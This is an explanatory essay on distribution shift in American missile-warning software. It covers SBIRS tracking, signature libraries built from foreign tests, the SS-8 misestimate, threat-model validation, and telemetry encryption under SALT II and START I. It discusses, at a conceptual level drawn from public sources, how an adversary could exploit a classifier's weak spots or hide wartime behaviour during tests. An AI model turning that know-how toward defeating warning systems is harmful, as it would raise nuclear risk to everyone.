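# New missiles, decoys and deceptive testing as distribution shift in missile attack detection

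## How missile warning works and what distribution shift means

Missile warning means detecting missile launches and reporting them to commanders and governments while there is still time to act. In the American system, satellites detect the heat of a rocket's exhaust, and radars later detect the missile itself. Before anyone reads a report, software groups points of heat into tracks, separates missiles from other heat sources, and helps identify each missile's type. Engineers build this software from records of past launches, intelligence estimates of foreign weapons, and simulations, but they have no data from a large nuclear attack because none has ever happened.

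A model that works well on the data it was built on can fail on other data, even if its code has no faults. The difference between the two sets of data is called distribution shift. It occurs for a medical classifier when a hospital buys a new scanner. For missile warning software, it occurs when a state fields a new missile, adds decoys, or hides during tests what it would do in war, or when the usual pattern of space launches and regional wars changes. The harm depends on which part of the data has changed and on how the rest of the warning chain handles a wrong answer.

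### One launch, from plume to president

The most detailed public account of American procedure is Strategic Instruction 534-16, which US Strategic Command, the headquarters responsible for American nuclear forces, issued in September 2011. The Nautilus Institute, a security research organisation, obtained a redacted copy of the 111-page document in 2018 under the Freedom of Information Act. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026), by the institute's director, quotes it at length. Hayes grants that a newer instruction may have replaced it but thinks the main design still holds. Some of the hardware is no longer in use. *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* (Albon, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Space Force retired the last two infrared satellites of the Defense Support Program, which the US military began launching in 1970.

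An intercontinental missile's motors burn for roughly three to five minutes after launch, a period called the boost phase, and their exhaust shines brightly in the infrared. The satellites now watching for it belong to the Space Based Infrared System, or SBIRS. According to the U.S. Space Force's 2023 fact sheet *Space Based Infrared System*, each high-orbit satellite carries a scanner that sweeps the Earth continuously and a second sensor, the step-starer, that can dwell on a chosen region and revisit it quickly. The satellite does some processing on board and sends down the events it has detected, along with the raw scene so that ground computers can process the same data again.

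Software on the ground, mainly at Buckley Space Force Base in Colorado, links successive detections into a track, a moving point with a position, a heading and a varying brightness. Two satellites viewing from different angles can place that point in three dimensions. Under the 2011 instruction, a theatre region counted as fully covered only if the satellites had this stereo view of all of it. The track is then assigned to a missile class, a step called typing. Strategic Command listed a wrong type as a formal reporting error, alongside false reports and missed launches, because the type prompts particular actions further up the chain.

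An operator then releases the report. At the sites that serve regional commanders, the peacetime rule in 2011 required two separate actions to send a message, such as pressing the release button twice. In a crisis, the site commander could waive the second action.

Once the motors burn out, the satellites lose the missile's brightest signal and it coasts through midcourse. Radars in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, North Dakota, Greenland and England can detect it when it rises above their horizon, if it flies toward them. Space Operations Command's *Space Warning Squadrons* (2022), a directive to the units that run both kinds of sensor, states that infrared warning cannot by itself provide unambiguous strategic warning, which is why the system looks for dual phenomenology, confirmation by a sensor that relies on different physics. Reports from both go to the Missile Warning Center and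 to NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air and space defence command. NORAD's commander assesses whether North America is under attack, and the assessment goes to the US president and the Canadian prime minister, among others.

### An error rate that can move but not vanish

Strategic Command divided missile warning into three roles. Detection means picking out a launch or a nuclear explosion from aurora, solar glare, interference and known satellites. Discrimination means working out whether the event threatens American interests, using information such as its location and heading. (In missile defence, the same word usually means telling warheads from decoys.) Notification means passing the result to the command centres.

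Each role has what the instruction calls an anomalous report rate. Strategic Command wrote that staff can adjust the relationship between performance and that rate, but that "the anomalous report potential can never be eliminated". The reason comes from elementary detection theory. Suppose the software scores each track and reports every track that scores above a threshold. If some sunlit clouds score higher than some dim missiles, no threshold can catch every missile without also reporting some clouds. A lower threshold catches more missiles but reports more clouds, while a higher one reports fewer of both.

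Whoever sets the threshold bases it on how missiles and false tracks have scored in the past. If next year's missiles burn dimmer, the same threshold will miss a larger share of them, and the console may not show the change.

The right threshold depends on who receives the warning. A short-range missile may land within minutes, so regional commanders adopted what the instruction calls assured warning. They want reports as fast as possible and accept that more of them will be false. A false report sends troops to shelter unnecessarily, which is tolerable. For warning of an attack on North America, Strategic Command demanded reports that are timely, accurate, continuous and unambiguous, and tolerated little error.

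The two kinds of warning share satellites and a ground station, so a flaw in how the software handles a new kind of plume could affect both, with very different consequences. Hayes harshly criticizes the word "unambiguous" and thinks a system designed around such information is likely to mislead its users, since real information usually arrives degraded. That seems right for any single sensor. The requirement makes more sense if it applies to the whole chain, including the radars and the people. Much of this subject is about how far the chain can meet that requirement when the data shift.

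### No attack to learn from

The only nuclear weapons ever used in war fell from aircraft in 1945. No sensor has recorded a nuclear missile strike, let alone one with hundreds of missiles launched together, so anyone who builds or tests warning software has to use substitutes for real attack data.

Foreign flight tests are the closest substitute for data from a real attack, and they supply most of what outsiders can learn about how a particular missile looks in flight. But a test usually involves one missile, launched on a familiar range at a time that suits the testers. Domestic test flights give cleaner data, though they cover a country's own missiles rather than an adversary's. Space launches resemble long-range missile launches for the first few minutes.

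The only real salvos come from conventional wars. Iran launched more than 150 missiles at Israel within hours in April 2024 and nearly 200 that October, according to *Seconds Matter* (Ayre, 2026), a Space Force profile of an officer who worked during both attacks. Crews tracked and reported the missiles through SBIRS, and they used what they had learned in April to speed up processing in October. These were large launches by a hostile state, but the missiles were regional weapons with conventional warheads and shorter flights than an attack on North America would involve.

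Simulation fills the remaining gaps. *Intelligent Decision Support for Target Tracking Analysis and Characterization* describes a research tool that classifies infrared satellite data and filters out false data. Its developers trained it on synthetic data that imitated operational difficulties and tried it with six Space Force satellite operators. The Space Force has also funded Project Paladin, a spacecraft whose payloads would physically recreate scenarios for sensors on the ground and in orbit to observe.

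Each substitute differs from an attack in ways that might matter, so distribution shift exists from the day the software goes into use, before any foreign engineer has changed anything. A second and possibly worse difficulty is that nobody can directly measure the errors this shift causes. In most fields, a developer who suspects a shift can collect a few hundred examples from the new setting, label them and count the errors. In missile warning, developers can only extrapolate an error rate for attacks from other data.

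Analysts and officials have both acknowledged parts of this. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues, 2023), a study for the US State Department, lists shortcomings in training data among the technical problems through which AI could raise nuclear risk. In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, invited bids for software to identify space and missile threats. It complained that existing tools struggle to "keep threat models current" (quoted in Peck, 2026, *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*). The office has some reason to criticize existing tools when it is asking for new ones, but this is still the customer's own account of the problem.

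### Four ways the data can change

Write x for what the sensors measure about a track, such as brightness over time, speed, heading and launch point. Write y for the correct label, such as a missile type or "false track". The data behind the software follow some joint distribution p(x, y), which factors in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(y|x) p(x) = p(x|y) p(y)

Here p(x) describes how often each kind of measurement occurs, and p(y) how often each class occurs. p(x|y) describes the sensor measurements a given class produces, and p(y|x) how likely each class is given the measurement. A classifier estimates p(y|x). The kinds of shift differ in which factor changes and which stays fixed.

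In covariate shift, p(x) changes but p(y|x) does not. Suppose a state moves a familiar missile to a base much farther north, so that satellites now see its plume at a low angle, through more air. Measurements that were rare in the old data become common. If each measurement still indicates the same missile as before, the only problem is that the model had few such examples to learn from and fitted them loosely. Developers can often correct this by weighting each old example by p_new(x)/p_old(x), so that the rare but relevant ones count for more. This fails where p_old(x) is zero, because there are no old examples to weight.

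In prior shift, p(y) changes and p(x|y) does not. For example, when a war breaks out, a missile type that appeared once a month might appear many times a day while looking the same as before. The same measurement should then give a higher probability that a missile is present. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a track's features are 200 times as likely to come from a missile as from a false source. Bayes' rule gives a probability of about 17% that the track is a missile if one track in 1,000 is, and about 91% if one in 20 is. Software that still uses the peacetime frequency during the war will therefore greatly underestimate this probability. The correction is simple arithmetic once the new frequencies are known, but early in a war nobody knows them.

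Concept shift changes the right answer for the same input. For example, a booster may have flown from one pad for ten years, always carrying a satellite, so that its plume has come to mean "space launch, no threat". If the state then puts a weapon on it, the warning satellites record the same x as before, but p(y|x) has changed. (Prior shift also changes p(y|x), through Bayes' rule, but each class keeps its old appearance. Here, weapons have taken on an appearance that used to belong to satellite launchers.) Studying the plume more closely will not help, because it looks the same with either payload, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as the later trajectory or intelligence about the payload.

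The last case is a class missing from the old data, such as a new missile whose burn time and brightness match nothing in the signature library. Its p(y) in the old data was zero, and a prior of zero stays zero whatever the likelihood. An ordinary classifier divides a total probability of one among its existing classes, so it must assign the new missile to one of them, and it may do so with high confidence. Open-set recognition is meant to avoid this by allowing the software to output "none of the known classes".

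Real changes usually combine these kinds of shift. A state that replaces an old liquid-fuelled missile with a solid-fuelled one adds a new class, makes an old one rarer and, if the two look alike, changes what some measurements mean. The distinctions are still useful because each kind of shift needs a different remedy. Reweighting old data, for example, does not correct for a new class.

### When an opponent chooses the change

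Most research on distribution shift assumes that the world changes without regard to the model, as cloud cover does. A state planning an attack might instead try to create the conditions in which a classifier is weakest.

Suppose a classifier f fails on 1% of plausible burn profiles, all of them in one corner of the range. If missile designs change at random within that range, about one launch in 100 goes wrong, and the average accuracy of 99% is a fair description of the software. An opponent who finds the corner can put every missile in it, and the average then describes nothing of interest. In symbols, let Q be the set of distributions an opponent could produce at a cost it would accept, and let L be the loss from a wrong answer. Under random change, the quantity that matters is the loss averaged over whatever shifts happen to occur. Against an opponent it is the worst case,

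max over q in Q of E_q[L(f(x), y)]

which can be far larger.

An opponent's control over timing makes the problem worse. Natural drift tends to be gradual and causes small errors that a monitoring team can notice, but an opponent can withhold a change until it attacks, so that every earlier check finds nothing wrong. The opponent also has some influence over the old data, because much of it comes from tests it conducts in view of foreign sensors. A state can therefore create a gap between the two distributions by changing either what it reveals in peacetime or what it does in war.

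The set Q limits what an opponent can do. A missile that must carry a given warhead 10,000 kilometres has to release a great deal of energy in a few minutes, which restricts how much its designers can change what a satellite sees. An opponent needs to test a trick to be confident that it works, and the test may be observed. The opponent also has to guess where the corner is without access to the software. Most new missiles are built to fly farther, survive longer or get past defences. The trouble they cause a classifier is a by-product, so they fall somewhere between weather and deception as a source of distribution shift. The worst case is therefore a poor forecast of what a typical new missile will do, but it is the right case to consider if the concern is a planned attack.

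### The best-documented use of machine learning

Most public evidence of machine learning in this chain comes from one American project, False Track Reduction Using Machine Learning, which Northrop Grumman developed for SBIRS. It began as the winning entry in an internal Space Force competition. According to the official account, *Inaugural "Fight Tonight" Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* (Sodders, 2023), Space Force staff were following more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, nearly all false, and expected more as the number of satellites grew and wars continued. The project had a budget of $5.4 million.

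The algorithms use dozens of features of each track, including motion, speed and altitude, to label it real or false as the data arrive. The example tracks came from operational logs. The design adds a sorting step to the existing processing software without otherwise changing it. In a proof-of-concept study on more than 100,000 real and false tracks, the team reported cutting false tracks by 80% without losing any real events.

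The second half of that result is more reassuring the more real events the study included, but the announcement gives only the combined total. When a test on n real events loses none, the true loss rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. The same announcement gives a ratio of some 1,200 false alarms to each real event, which is hard to reconcile with other public counts. If the study kept that ratio, it included only about 83 real tracks, and the bound is near 4%. If the team added extra real launches, which would have been sensible, the bound is lower. In either case, the bound applies only to missiles like those in the logs.

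Accounts of the operator's role differ slightly. John Stengel, a director at Northrop Grumman, told C4ISRNET, a defence technology news site, that the software marks a track as doubtful but still presents it to the operator, who decides. Stengel had never heard of anyone proposing to replace the human. Sodders describes the aim as reducing the number of false events that operators see at all. The difference matters for an unfamiliar kind of missile, because a track that is wrongly filtered out may never reach a person, while one that is wrongly flagged still does, though the error takes up some of the operator's attention and perhaps reduces their confidence. A system could hide the least credible tracks and flag the doubtful ones, but no public description covers this.

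Stengel acknowledged that the software depends on its training data, and that developers have to update the training scenarios when countries modify their weapons or build new ones. Better sensors also cause problems, because a more sensitive instrument produces more false tracks. This is both a covariate shift and a prior shift, and the side operating the sensors causes it. Telling real missiles from false tracks is probably one of the classification tasks less affected by distribution shift. Any long-range missile has to climb and accelerate for minutes in a way that glare and aurora do not, so the software may well classify a new design as real even if it has never encountered one. This is an inference from physics that Northrop Grumman has published no test of, and it does not extend to identifying the missile's type.

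There appears to be no public confirmation that the software entered service. Sodders gave the first three months of 2025 as the target for operational acceptance, and Reim, in *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%*, also reported that use would start that year. In September 2025 a squadron at Buckley accepted different data-processing software, developed under a programme called FORGE, which will serve SBIRS and its successors. Space Operations Command did not mention False Track Reduction in its announcement. The contractor, SciTec (2025), advertises machine learning throughout the FORGE software but does not say what it does there. Some machine learning has therefore very likely reached operational missile warning in the United States, but it cannot be shown to include False Track Reduction, the one project with published figures.

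### What is secret

The signature library is secret, and so are the rules for typing a missile, the thresholds for releasing a report and the contents of any training set. Strategic Command blacked out the ten measures by which it judged theatre warning and parts of its definition of a mistyped event. Other public sources reveal some of what was removed from the instruction, such as the site of a relay station in the Pacific, which Hayes notes. But no government has published how often its warning software mistypes a missile, or how that rate changed after a new missile appeared.

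The evidence for the rest therefore varies in kind and strength. Official documents, released instructions and the record of past incidents show how the American chain works and what its managers worry about. Physics shows what a missile can and cannot hide. Experiments in other fields, on photographs or civilian radar data, show how classifiers behave under shift, but applying those results to missile warning is always an inference. The evidence is also uneven across countries. McDonnell and colleagues found the United States far more open about military uses of AI than Russia or China, so outsiders can examine the American system most closely and know much less about how the other two countries would handle an unfamiliar track.

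## How intelligence on foreign tests becomes a signature library

American manuals, audits and declassified histories describe much of how a foreign test flight becomes an entry in the secret signature library. Sensors record the flight. Analysts then work out what kind of missile would have flown that way, and modellers compute how it would look from other angles and in other weather. Both fill gaps in the measurements with assumptions. No public document appears to describe the last step, in which someone loads the result into the warning software.

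### Recording the flight

Collection often begins before the launch. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of the date, launch area and impact area of every long-range ballistic missile launch. States also tend to warn ships and aircraft away from the impact area of a test. These notices give other states time to move a ship or an aircraft into position to observe the test. North Korea often gives no notice, so only sensors that are already in position can record the launch.

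Infrared satellites watch all the time. Lockheed Martin's *SBIRS*, the manufacturer's page for the satellites, lists technical intelligence as a mission alongside missile warning. According to *SBIRS GEO Satellites Track Missiles Using Infrared Data*, a trade article in Microwaves & RF, staff can replay the recorded data after the launch report has gone out, study the missile's performance and update the database. The examples therefore come from the same sensors that must recognise the missile in war, so developers avoid one common cause of distribution shift, a change of sensor, until a new generation of satellites takes over.

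Missile warning and intelligence gathering have overlapped from early on. *Space-Based Early Warning* (Richelson, 2013), a history based on declassified documents, describes a 1967 memo on a possible infrared satellite that would have gathered intelligence on Soviet missile launches and supplemented the planned warning satellites. A year earlier, American test satellites had detected the SS-N-6, a Soviet submarine-launched missile with an extraordinarily dim plume. The Defense Support Program later detected thousands of launches over four decades, including many of short-range missiles.

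Radars follow the missile after its motors stop. Cobra Dane, a large fixed radar on Shemya Island in the western Aleutians, began tracking Soviet test flights towards the Kamchatka peninsula in 1977. DefenceTalk also lists it among the radars of American missile defence. The curve of the Earth blocks its view of launches in the Russian interior, so it records the later trajectory, the number of objects and the radar return of each. Radars on ships can get closer to impact areas in the open ocean. Cobra Judy, a ship-borne radar, entered service in 1981, and Cobra King replaced it in 2014. The crew of the RC-135S Cobra Ball aircraft can point infrared and optical instruments at a warhead as it falls.

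Telemetry is the most detailed source when analysts can read it. A missile under test radios engineering readings, such as acceleration and engine pressure, to its designers. Foreign receivers can record these readings too unless the designers encrypt the signal. A chart in a briefing by the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA, 2025) shows human sources, intercepted communications, imagery and open publications feeding the same analysis, which ends in design, modelling and simulation.

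### What a trajectory leaves open

Suppose that a stage burns with constant thrust F and uses propellant at a constant rate k, and that the missile starts with mass m₀. Ignoring air resistance, an accelerometer on board measures thrust divided by the remaining mass:

a = F/(m₀ − kt)

Inverting both sides gives

1/a = m₀/F − t/c, where c = F/k

The reciprocal of acceleration, 1/a, falls in a straight line over time. The slope gives the effective exhaust velocity, c, which points to the kind of propellant. The starting value gives the initial mass per unit of thrust. If acceleration climbs from 20 to 60 metres per second squared in 100 seconds, c is 3,000 metres per second and the missile has burned two thirds of its starting mass. A sudden drop in acceleration, followed by a new line, shows that a stage has separated.

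None of this gives the missile's size. If F, m₀ and k all double, the line stays the same. Brandwein's *The SS-8 Controversy*, a formerly secret article the CIA released in 1996, compares the problem to studying a car through its dashboard dials. An engineer could tell what kind of engine the car had, but would struggle to decide whether the engine belonged in a Volkswagen or a Cadillac.

Analysts need a separate measurement to set the scale. They can get it from a photograph of the missile or its launcher, the radar return, the drag on the falling warhead, or the brightness of the plume, which increases roughly with the rate at which the motor burns propellant.

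### An estimate wrong by a factor of six to eight

Brandwein wrote about a case in which analysts lacked a reliable measurement of that kind. The Soviet Union first launched the SS-8, as American analysts called it, on 9 April 1961, two months after another new missile, the SS-7. That October, the Soviet Union fired two missiles into the Pacific, and American sensors briefly recorded optical data on one re-entry vehicle, the casing that carries the warhead, as it glowed in the atmosphere.

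Scientists under contract to the Air Force combined those images with telemetry to calculate the drag. The rate at which air slows a falling object depends on its mass divided by the product of its frontal area and drag coefficient, so they had to assume a shape to estimate the weight. They chose a cone with a rounded tip and arrived at about 25,000 pounds, but the true weight was between 3,000 and 4,000 pounds.

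Other analysts doubted the result early. The second stage's telemetry resembled that of a space launcher's upper stage, whose engine was much too weak for such a load. They also plotted shutdown time against thrust for engines of known size, most of them American, and inferred from the curve that the SS-8 had a small engine. Their opponents replied that shutdown time depends on valve design, and produced test records in which a new valve stopped an Atlas engine in a fraction of the usual time. The curve was right about the SS-8, but the objection was sound, because a relationship fitted to one set of engines may not hold for an engine built differently. A classifier trained on known missiles has the same weakness when it encounters a missile of a different design.

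By early 1963 the official estimate described two possible missiles, a small one weighing 160,000 pounds at launch and a large one weighing 660,000. A panel of outside scientists spent a week on the evidence that summer and leaned towards the small one, as did the national estimate in October. The Air Force and the Defense Intelligence Agency still dissented. The argument ended in November 1964, more than three and a half years after the first flight, when the Soviet Union showed the missile in a parade.

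The panel also found that the evidence on the SS-7 was hardly better than the evidence on the SS-8. Nobody had argued about the SS-7 because analysts had expected a small missile. Lack of dissent over a library entry is therefore poor evidence that the entry is sound. Brandwein thought analysts should follow the data rather than reason from what the Soviet Union supposedly needed. He wrote after the answer was known, about a dispute the Air Force had lost, but the SS-7 episode supports his view.

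If anyone had built warning software on the belief that the SS-8 was large, it would have been set to look for a plume roughly four times too bright, assuming that brightness is proportional to propellant flow. Infrared satellites now measure brightness directly, so an error that large seems less likely for a missile whose engines burn within their view. The United States had no such measurement in 1961, and Richelson dates the first clear demonstration of launch detection from orbit to May 1963.

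Analysts can also misjudge the number of missiles. Between 1957 and 1961, American intelligence overestimated the Soviet Union's ability to produce and deploy intercontinental missiles, while British analysts with much the same raw information made more accurate estimates. In a classifier, an error in a missile's estimated size distorts p(x|y), the expected appearance of a class, while an error in the estimated number of missiles distorts p(y), the expected frequency of that class.

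### Predicting views that no sensor has had

A test shows the missile from only a few directions and in one day's weather. Modellers fill in the other views by calculation. The brightness E that reaches a satellite at distance R is, in simplified form,

E = (1/R²) ∫ J(λ, θ, h) τ(λ) dλ

The integral runs over the wavelengths the sensor detects. J is the infrared intensity the plume emits at wavelength λ, in direction θ, when the missile is at altitude h. τ is the fraction of that intensity that gets through the air along the line of sight. To compute J, modellers start from the engine and propellant, work out what hot gases leave the nozzle, and simulate how those gases spread and keep burning in the surrounding air. A second model computes τ for a given path, humidity and cloud.

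A recorded flight tests the combined result for only one direction and one path at each altitude. An error in J may have cancelled an opposite error in τ, and the two may not cancel from another angle. Suppose the model assumes that the air lets through 70% of the light straight up. A satellite 15 degrees above the missile's horizon looks through about 3.9 times as much air, so the model predicts that 0.7^3.9, or about 25%, of the light gets through. If the true vertical figure is 60%, the signal is only a seventh weaker than predicted from directly overhead, but little more than half the predicted strength at the low angle. (These transmission figures are invented, and real infrared bands do not follow the power law exactly.) The error shrinks as the missile climbs out of the thick air, so it matters most for early detection and for identifying the missile type from the first part of the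 burn.

Modellers can test the method on missiles they know completely. The 1963 trial that Richelson describes used scheduled launches of American Minuteman and Polaris missiles. Similar comparisons today could show whether the plume and atmosphere models are sound, but they are a weaker test of predictions for a foreign engine whose propellant composition analysts have had to guess.

### A handful of flights

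The SS-8 estimate depended on a brief recording of a single re-entry. No government publishes how many flights each library entry is based on today, but public totals suggest that the number is often small. According to GAO's *Missile Defense* (2019), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, ballistic missile flight tests rose from about 70 in 2005 to nearly 180 in 2016. In 2018 the Missile Defense Agency, which develops US missile defences, wanted data on 119 threat missiles. Even if spread evenly across those missiles, 180 tests a year would give each one three flights every two years. In practice, states concentrate their tests on missiles in development, and some older types may go years without one.

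Suppose that analysts have timed n flights of a missile, and that the burn times scatter normally with a sample standard deviation s. The 95% prediction interval for the next flight extends on either side of the average by

t · s · √(1 + 1/n)

where t comes from Student's distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom and grows quickly as n falls. With s at 3 seconds, the margin is about 6 seconds after 20 flights, 15 seconds after three and 47 seconds after two. One flight gives no estimate of the scatter at all.

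A wide interval overlaps those of other missiles and makes a missile's type ambiguous, so developers may be tempted to draw a narrower one. If they have only three flights and set the interval at two standard deviations either side of the average, as they might with plenty of data, about 23% of genuine launches will on average fall outside it, rather than the expected 5% or so.

Even these figures are probably too favourable, because they treat an attack as another draw from the same source as the tests. Flights in one programme often share a range and a heading, so an error due to viewing angle recurs in all of them and averaging does not remove it. Designers also change a missile between early flights, and may do so to mislead observers, which is a separate problem. But the formula also ignores that a stage cannot burn more propellant than it can hold, and that analysts who have studied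 a country's earlier engines can rule out many designs. An entry based on three flights and a good engineering model may therefore be better than the statistics alone suggest, though how much better depends on the model, which somebody has to check.

### Who builds the models, and how long it takes

The United States divides this work by type of weapon. The Missile and Space Intelligence Center in Alabama, part of the Defense Intelligence Agency, covers ballistic missiles with ranges up to 1,000 kilometres. The Air Force's National Air and Space Intelligence Center in Ohio covers longer-range ones, including intercontinental missiles. It also prepares the public survey of foreign missiles that NASIC (2021) announced. Naval intelligence handles missiles launched from submarines, and an Army centre studies launch vehicles. A joint committee has coordinated the ballistic missile work since 2010.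 The National Space Intelligence Center, under the Space Force, covers foreign satellites and anti-satellite weapons.

None of them can study everything at once. Pamela McCue, the Alabama centre's director, described its approach as risk management in *Missile, Space Intelligence Center Saves Warfighter Lives* (Pellerin, 2013). The centre had fewer staff than in the Cold War and faced more kinds of weapon. Its staff worked on the most important ones "knowing that we can't cover everything".

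The defence intelligence product closest to a library entry is the reference document, which gives one missile's size, performance and signature as a sensor would detect it. Officials told GAO that each document takes months to prepare, and sometimes a year or longer. The officials wanted customers to specify which facts they needed. The Missile Defense Agency replied that it often could not know this in advance and preferred to have everything.

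Broader assessments of whole countries were even more delayed. In 2019 the agency was basing design decisions on assessments written between 2014 and 2016, although it had asked for new ones in 2016 and 2017. The agency reported that it and the intelligence centres had quickly modelled several newly observed missiles, but other, less urgent work could still have faced a long queue.

The validation of threat models was weaker than their production. Defense Department policy required the Defense Intelligence Agency to validate models of foreign missiles, yet the Missile Defense Agency had not had any of its own threat models validated since 2004. Its officials thought it impractical to give intelligence staff the access they wanted. Intelligence officials worried about the engineering judgements inside the models and about caveats being lost when data changed hands. They had reason to worry,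 because a software developer who receives only a number does not see a footnote of dissent like the one on the SS-8. GAO had also found in an earlier audit that the Missile Defense Agency used many models in ground tests from 2015 to 2017 without certification for that use.

The two sides signed an agreement in May 2022 and set up a permanent Joint Threat Modeling Program. GAO has since closed all its recommendations as implemented, citing regular meetings and the new joint procedures. It did not report how long it now takes to complete an entry.

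These findings concern missile defence, but it is fairly safe to infer that they also apply to missile warning, because the same centres study the same missiles for both. The audit also shows that intelligence estimates reach operational software, because the Missile Defense Agency uses its threat models to build the algorithms that identify lethal objects.

### Only validated intelligence

Space Force headquarters found that units were improvising their own models of foreign space weapons. Since November 2025, the U.S. Space Force's *Threat Modeling, Simulation, and Analysis Guidance* (2025), also known as Instruction 16-1002, has required units to build threat models only from intelligence that the responsible defence intelligence organisations have validated. Units may use only models that those organisations have produced or validated.

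The instruction permits four kinds of model:

- Parametric models record a system's capabilities, performance, limits and weaknesses as data.
- Physical models describe its shape and materials. Signature models belong here, and modellers derive them from an approved computer-aided design.
- Behavioural models represent how the system responds to events.
- Physics-based models simulate its performance over time.

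It makes sense to derive a satellite's signature from a design drawing, because its radar return and reflected sunlight depend on its shape. Most of the infrared from a missile under power comes from the exhaust, so the estimate of the engine matters more. The document is about space and counterspace threats, and the centre that enforces it has no authority over ballistic missiles. The ban itself applies to all threat models in Space Force modelling, but it is unclear whether this includes the signature library in the warning software.

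For ballistic missiles, the nearest equivalent is the Department of Defense's *DoD Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation* (2024), which makes the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency the final validation authority for any model of foreign forces. It governs who approves the finished model and does not expressly limit the intelligence that goes into it. A companion manual, the Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024), covers threat models and missile defence. It prohibits testers from accrediting a model until it has been validated for the conditions in which they mean to use it. This requirement would be hard to meet in full for a large nuclear attack.

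The case for the Space Force rule is that developers have a stake in how threats are modelled. GAO cites a 2008 publication by the Aerospace Corporation, a federally funded research centre, on the pressure modellers face to tailor their models of enemy missiles to whatever defence is currently feasible. Shared, validated models make such tailoring harder and allow tests to be compared.

The drawback is that every model repeats the same mistakes. Validation by the intelligence centres shows that a model agrees with their best judgement, but that judgement can be wrong. In 1962, part of the intelligence community wrongly believed that the SS-8 was a giant missile. If the training data, the test data and the simulated attack all derive from one wrong estimate, the software can still pass every test. The rule reduces this risk slightly because it allows official projections of future forces as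 well as existing weapons.

It also allows "excursions", in which analysts depart from the intelligence record if they label the work, explain how and why it differs, and consult the National Space Intelligence Center when the threat data go beyond that record. But excursions are allowed only for uses not covered by the two Defense Department documents, and the first of those covers any model that supports the department's processes, products or procedures, so a literal reading would permit very few. The drafters probably meant to keep excursions out of formal testing and acquisition but allow them in exploratory studies.

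The restriction seems right for a final test, but it would be a mistake when training a classifier. The official estimate is one point inside a range of possible missiles, and a classifier trained only on that point will be unprepared for the rest. The Missile Defense Agency already works with ranges of threat parameters, and intelligence officials accepted that it had a legitimate need to go beyond what they had observed. In early 1963, it would have been sensible to train on both versions of the SS-8 and on some missiles between them.

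## Telemetry encryption and tests that hide wartime behaviour

Signature libraries depend on other states' test flights, and those states can limit what outsiders learn from each flight. A state can encrypt the telemetry that the missile radios to the ground, fly the missile on a path it would never use in an attack, or leave some equipment off the missile. From 1994 to 2009, a treaty required the United States and Russia to share almost all telemetry from their long-range missile tests, but since February 2026 no treaty has required them to share any.

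### What only the missile can report

Satellites and radars measure where a missile is, and analysts have to work out its acceleration from successive positions. From three positions x₁, x₂ and x₃ along one direction, measured at intervals of Δt, the estimate is

a ≈ (x₁ − 2x₂ + x₃)/Δt²

If each position has an independent error of typical size σ, the acceleration estimate has an error of √6·σ/Δt². With position errors of 500 metres and ten seconds between measurements (invented figures), that is about 12 metres per second squared, a large error for a missile accelerating at 20 to 60. Analysts can reduce the error by fitting a smooth curve through many positions, but smoothing blurs sudden changes, such as a stage separating. An onboard accelerometer avoids the problem because it measures acceleration directly.

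Other telemetry covers things that outside sensors cannot measure, such as engine pressure or the command to release a warhead. A missile can perform the manoeuvre for releasing a warhead without releasing anything. Radar then detects no extra object, but the telemetry shows the command. SALT II, a 1979 agreement to limit American and Soviet long-range nuclear forces, capped the number of such manoeuvres in a test "whether or not a reentry vehicle is actually released", according to the text hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, a research group.

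A testing state can withhold telemetry in several ways, some of which let foreign receivers learn more than others. Encryption hides the content, but receivers can still find the direction of the signal, and its Doppler shift may reveal how fast the missile is approaching or receding. If the missile records the data on board for later recovery, there is no signal to receive. Transmitting at low power leaves a signal that only nearby receivers can read. Signal strength drops with the square of distance, so if the state cuts the power to a hundredth, a listening station that could read the signal from 1,000 kilometres away would have to come within 100 kilometres.

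Encryption does not change the heat of the exhaust, so infrared satellites still record the flight and the warning software loses no examples. But analysts have less telemetry to check their engineering model of the missile against, so a wrong assumption about the engine can go uncorrected for longer. This is an inference from how analysts build the library, and no government has published a measurement of the effect.

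### SALT II and the quarrel over encryption

SALT II let each side choose how to transmit telemetry, including in encrypted form, but banned deliberate denial of telemetry "whenever such denial impedes verification" of the treaty. It also banned concealing the link between a missile and its launcher during tests. Tests of penetration aids were exempt from the ban on concealment, so each side could legally hide one of the things foreign analysts would most want to see.

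Each side had to know which measurements the other needed in order to apply the encryption rule. The Soviet Union encrypted much of its telemetry and invited the United States to name the data it was missing. American officials declined because naming the data would have revealed what they could already read. Both positions were reasonable, but together they made the rule almost impossible to enforce.

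The US Senate never ratified SALT II, but the US and Soviet governments said they would observe it. President Reagan gave up that policy in 1986. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, lists encryption of flight-test telemetry among the Soviet violations he cited, along with too many launch vehicles and a second new type of missile, the SS-25. The Soviet Union said the SS-25 was a modernised version of an older missile. Whether it was depended partly on weight and payload, which telemetry helps to determine. The dispute over encryption was about whether the Soviet Union had encrypted enough telemetry, and of the right kind, to break the rule, since nobody seriously disputed that it encrypted some.

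### START I opened the recordings

START I, which the two countries signed in 1991, avoided this problem by banning nearly all encryption. The US government explained the rules in its *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Telemetric Information*. Each side had to broadcast the telemetry from every flight test of a long-range ballistic missile and then hand over tapes of it within 50 days of the flight. An amended text of the protocol allowed 65 days.

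Raw telemetry tapes are of little use without the information needed to interpret them. START I therefore required the testing side to describe the data format and supply the factors for converting the relevant readings into acceleration, along with the times at which stages and warheads separated. The testing side also had to provide an acceleration profile for every stage. The treaty did not require any particular instrument, so a state could have flown a missile with few sensors. But even if it had measured nothing, it would still have had to give the other side a profile based on its engineers' estimates.

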